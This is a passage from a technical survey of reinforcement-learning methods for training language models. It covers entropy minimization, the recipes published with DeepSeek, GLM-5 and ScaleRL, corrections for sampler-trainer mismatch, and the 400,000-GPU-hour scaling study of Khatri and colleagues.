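Several 2025 papers found that minimizing entropy improves performance, which suggests that high entropy is not valuable in itself. Gao and colleagues achieved this with only ten steps on one unlabeled example, and *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* reports gains across several model families. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) minimizes semantic entropy, the opposite of how SENT uses it, so that the model learns to give consistent answers without being shown the correct ones.

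These results conflict less with the work on collapse than they seem to, because the models and training budgets differ. Ten steps of sharpening can remove randomness that was leading the model to wrong answers. Collapse is a problem in runs of hundreds or thousands of steps. In the programming study of intrinsic rewards, which followed entropy minimization for longer, accuracy on LiveCodeBench in one run peaked at 15.0% at step 20 and had fallen to 13.2% by step 103.

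The size of the gains also depends on the starting model. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* notes that Qwen's mathematics models often failed to follow instructions, so their scores started near zero, which inflated their gains. Models that already followed instructions well also improved, so formatting can't explain the whole effect.

Where the uncertainty lies in a response may be more useful than its overall level. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) restarted Qwen3 models from points inside their own responses, on 20 problems per model. When the original response was wrong, restarting at a high-entropy passage led to a correct answer more often than restarting at a low-entropy one. When the original was correct, the success was less repeatable from high-entropy passages. High entropy can therefore mean that a failed attempt was recoverable or that a successful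 one was lucky. In a related approach, *ERR+* (2026) rewards reductions in uncertainty from step to step, whatever the level of entropy.

Nearly all the direct comparisons use Qwen models, so it is unclear how far their results apply to other models. Jin and colleagues report that their findings also hold for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and STEER improved results on a Llama and a Mistral model. But *OrderGrad* (2026) cites work that found training with verifiable rewards less effective on Llama than on Qwen, so a remedy that helps a model after a large early gain may do little for one that is still learning slowly.

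Random variation is at least as serious a limitation. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) compares ways of selecting training data, with 12 seeds for each. On Llama-3.1-8B, plain GRPO gained 10.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.75 to 12.33. An interval that wide implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 4 points. Hao and colleagues averaged two runs per method. If their runs varied as much, most of the differences between entropy methods would be too small to distinguish from chance.

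## Which techniques published training recipes keep

The technical reports that developers release with their models show which of these techniques are still in use. OpenAI described InstructGPT's training in 2022, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about how they train their current models, so the table below mostly covers models with open weights.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describe successive models from one company. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and gives separate recipes for reasoning and agents. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) describes an agent for long research tasks. ScaleRL is an experimental recipe from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). "None" means the published training objective has no such term.

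| Recipe | Value network | Advantage | Clipping | KL penalty to a reference | Entropy bonus | Correction for sampler mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | yes | GAE | PPO's | in the reward | none | none |
| *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, Dec 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, Jan 2025 | no | group mean and standard deviation | same limit up and down | in the loss | none | none |
| DAPO, Mar 2025 | no | group mean and standard deviation | 0.2 down, 0.28 up | none | none | none |
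| ScaleRL, Oct 2025 | no | group mean, batch standard deviation | cap on the token's weight (CISPO) | none | none | capped weight, 32-bit final layer |
| *DeepSeek-V3.2*, Dec 2025 | no | group mean | same limit up and down | in the loss, with corrected gradient | none | same experts, same excluded tokens, some responses dropped |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning, Feb 2026 | no | group mean and standard deviation | 0.2 down, 0.28 up | none | none | tokens dropped by IcePop's rule |
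| *GLM-5*, agents, Feb 2026 | no | group mean | tokens dropped outside a range, limits not stated | none | none | same rule as clipping, old responses dropped |
| *Marco DeepResearch*, Mar 2026 | no | relative to the group | same limit up and down | in the loss | none | none |
| *DeepSeek-V4*, Jun 2026 | no | GRPO | close to earlier models | close to earlier models | not stated | same 4-bit rounding of expert weights in both programs |

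### What disappeared and what grew

No recipe in the table after InstructGPT has a value network. The table probably exaggerates how widely value networks have been dropped, since most of its recipes derive from GRPO, which has none. Khatri and colleagues report that ByteDance trained large mixture-of-experts models with VAPO, which does have a value network.

None of the published objectives includes an entropy bonus, but some recipes use Clip-Higher to maintain entropy. Zhipu removed the KL penalty from its reasoning recipe to speed up learning, and Khatri and colleagues report that Mistral's Magistral and MiniMax-M1 were also trained without it. But DeepSeek kept the penalty and corrected its gradient.

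*DeepSeek-V3.2* and the reasoning recipe in *GLM-5* still use GRPO's averaging over each response, despite the criticism that it makes wrong answers longer. Dividing by the standard deviation is less common. The formula in *DeepSeek-V3.2* and the agent recipe in *GLM-5* only subtract the group mean.

Corrections for differences between the sampler and the trainer have grown the most. DeepSeek has made the trainer use the sampler's choice of experts since DeepSeek-V3-0324, released in March 2025, and calls this crucial for stability.

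DeepSeek also uses top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each position. If the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.95, a token with probability 0.50 is drawn about 52.6% of the time. Without the same exclusions in training, the ratio for that token would be 0.95 instead of 1 before any update, so DeepSeek applies them there too. DeepSeek also drops a response with a negative advantage if its tokens have, on average, lost too much probability since sampling.

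The reasoning recipe in *GLM-5* drops a token if the trainer's probability for it is less than half or more than twice the sampler's. The recipe also lists clipping limits of 0.2 and 0.28, but Zhipu describes the training as entirely on-policy. If that means one update per batch, only the rule for dropping tokens has any effect.

Zhipu found another source of mismatch in the model's attention, which uses only 2,048 selected positions from the earlier text. When it used selection routines that could give different results on the same input, performance fell drastically after a few steps and entropy dropped sharply. A slightly slower routine that always gives the same result fixed this. A numerical problem can therefore cause entropy to collapse, and an entropy bonus would not correct that problem.

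### Mathematics and long agent tasks

The two recipes in *GLM-5* differ mainly in how they handle old samples. The sampler may receive new weights several times during one long agent episode, so computing the exact old probabilities would require keeping many past versions of the model. Zhipu instead divides the current probability by the one recorded during sampling, and drops any token whose ratio is too high or too low, whatever the sign of its advantage. This rule replaces both PPO's clip and the separate mismatch correction.

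The agent recipe also discards a response if its oldest part was generated by weights too many versions behind the current ones. It excludes episodes that failed because the software environment crashed. If more than half of a group's episodes remain, it repeats valid ones to fill the group. Otherwise, it drops the group.

One recipe can cover several domains. DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and general requests in a single GRPO stage, though it varied the strength of the KL penalty between domains.

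The newest reports also use KL divergence for another purpose. DeepSeek trained V4's specialist models with GRPO, then replaced the mixed reinforcement-learning stage with distillation. The final model writes responses, and training reduces its divergence from more than ten specialist teachers on that text. *GLM-5* ends with a similar stage, in which the advantage of each token is

$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

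This needs no group baseline, so Zhipu samples one response per prompt. DeepSeek computes the divergence over the whole vocabulary because it considers single-token estimates too noisy and often unstable.

These reports are good evidence of which techniques developers use, but weaker evidence that those techniques work. DeepSeek and Zhipu say that several of their changes improved stability, but they mostly don't report scores with and without each change.

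### A study of 400,000 GPU-hours

Khatri and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison, which took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured its pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. The researchers fitted each run with the curve

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B},$$

where $R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $R_C$ the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours. $A$ is the ceiling that the run approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

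The first round of experiments changed one part of a GRPO-like baseline at a time, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per run. Computing the final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces sampler mismatch, raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Replacing DAPO's loss with CISPO or GSPO also raised it substantially. Sending new weights to the sampler while it was still generating responses mainly made training faster. The three ways of normalizing advantages gave similar results.

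The researchers combined the best choices into ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceilings all stayed within 0.02 of each other, about the variation between three identical runs. The choices still affected speed. For example, going back to DAPO's loss lowered $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77.

The two rounds differ because the techniques partly solve the same problems, so the first-round gains can't be added together. The same is true of the gains in VAPO's ablation. DAPO's loss is sensitive to numerical mismatch, so 32-bit numbers help it a lot, but they barely help CISPO on the 8-billion-parameter model. They did still help ScaleRL on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model.

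Larger batches, longer responses and a larger model raised ScaleRL's ceiling more clearly than any single technique did in the second round.

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling $A$ | GPU-hours for half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, batch of 768 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Responses of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

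The runs with batches of 768 and 2,048 had almost identical entropy at each step, although the larger batch did much better on other benchmarks. This is further evidence that entropy alone doesn't predict performance.

### Whole algorithms compared

Khatri and colleagues also compared ScaleRL with their own versions of the DeepSeek, DAPO, Magistral and MiniMax-M1 recipes. ScaleRL had the highest performance ceiling. The DeepSeek version became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more responses hit the length limit. The ranking is somewhat uncertain because Khatri and colleagues designed ScaleRL and only approximated the other recipes.

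The losses also differed in how much tuning they needed. Changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed its performance ceiling, while caps of 4, 5 and 8 made no significant difference to CISPO. GSPO worked poorly with its original clipping limits and well with limits about ten times wider, which may help explain why it failed in the TROLL experiments. Even then, some GSPO runs diverged, and on Scout, restarting from an earlier checkpoint didn't stop the divergence. CISPO stayed stable in these experiments but collapsed in some of Qi and colleagues' runs, so its stability probably depends on the rest of the setup.

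Lian (2025) ran a much smaller comparison in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, training models on the Countdown number puzzle with each algorithm and testing them on general reasoning benchmarks. All three algorithms improved on the base models. DAPO did best, but only without dynamic sampling, which replaces prompts whose responses all earned the same reward. Larger groups made training steadier and more accurate. Raising the KL coefficient helped at some values and hurt at others.

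The finding on group size may not hold in larger runs. Khatri and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 while keeping the total batch fixed, and the curves hardly changed. Larger groups may therefore help mostly when they also increase the total batch.

### Do small-scale rankings hold?

Some rankings reverse with more compute. According to the fitted curves, after 4,000 GPU-hours the run with a batch size of 768 has made 70% of its eventual gain, and the run with 2,048 only 15%. If both start from a pass rate of 0.3, the larger batch takes the lead at about 38,000 GPU-hours, so a short experiment would wrongly favor the smaller one. Batch size also determined whether PPO beat GRPO in Wei's agent experiments.

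Khatri and colleagues argue that fitting curves solves this problem because it lets researchers compare predicted ceilings instead of current scores. They predicted the second half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run from the first half, and the later results closely followed the prediction. However, their fitted curve implies that the run had made 93% of its eventual gain by the halfway point and 98% by the end, so there was little left to predict. Predicting from the first tenth of the run would better test whether curve fitting can help choose between methods with little compute.

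The curves also can't predict a collapse, because they describe stable runs. The baseline in the first round broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Results don't always carry over to larger models either, as tests of the 32-bit final layer and GSPO on Scout showed. The evidence covers mathematics and some programming, and the researchers leave multi-turn agents to future work.
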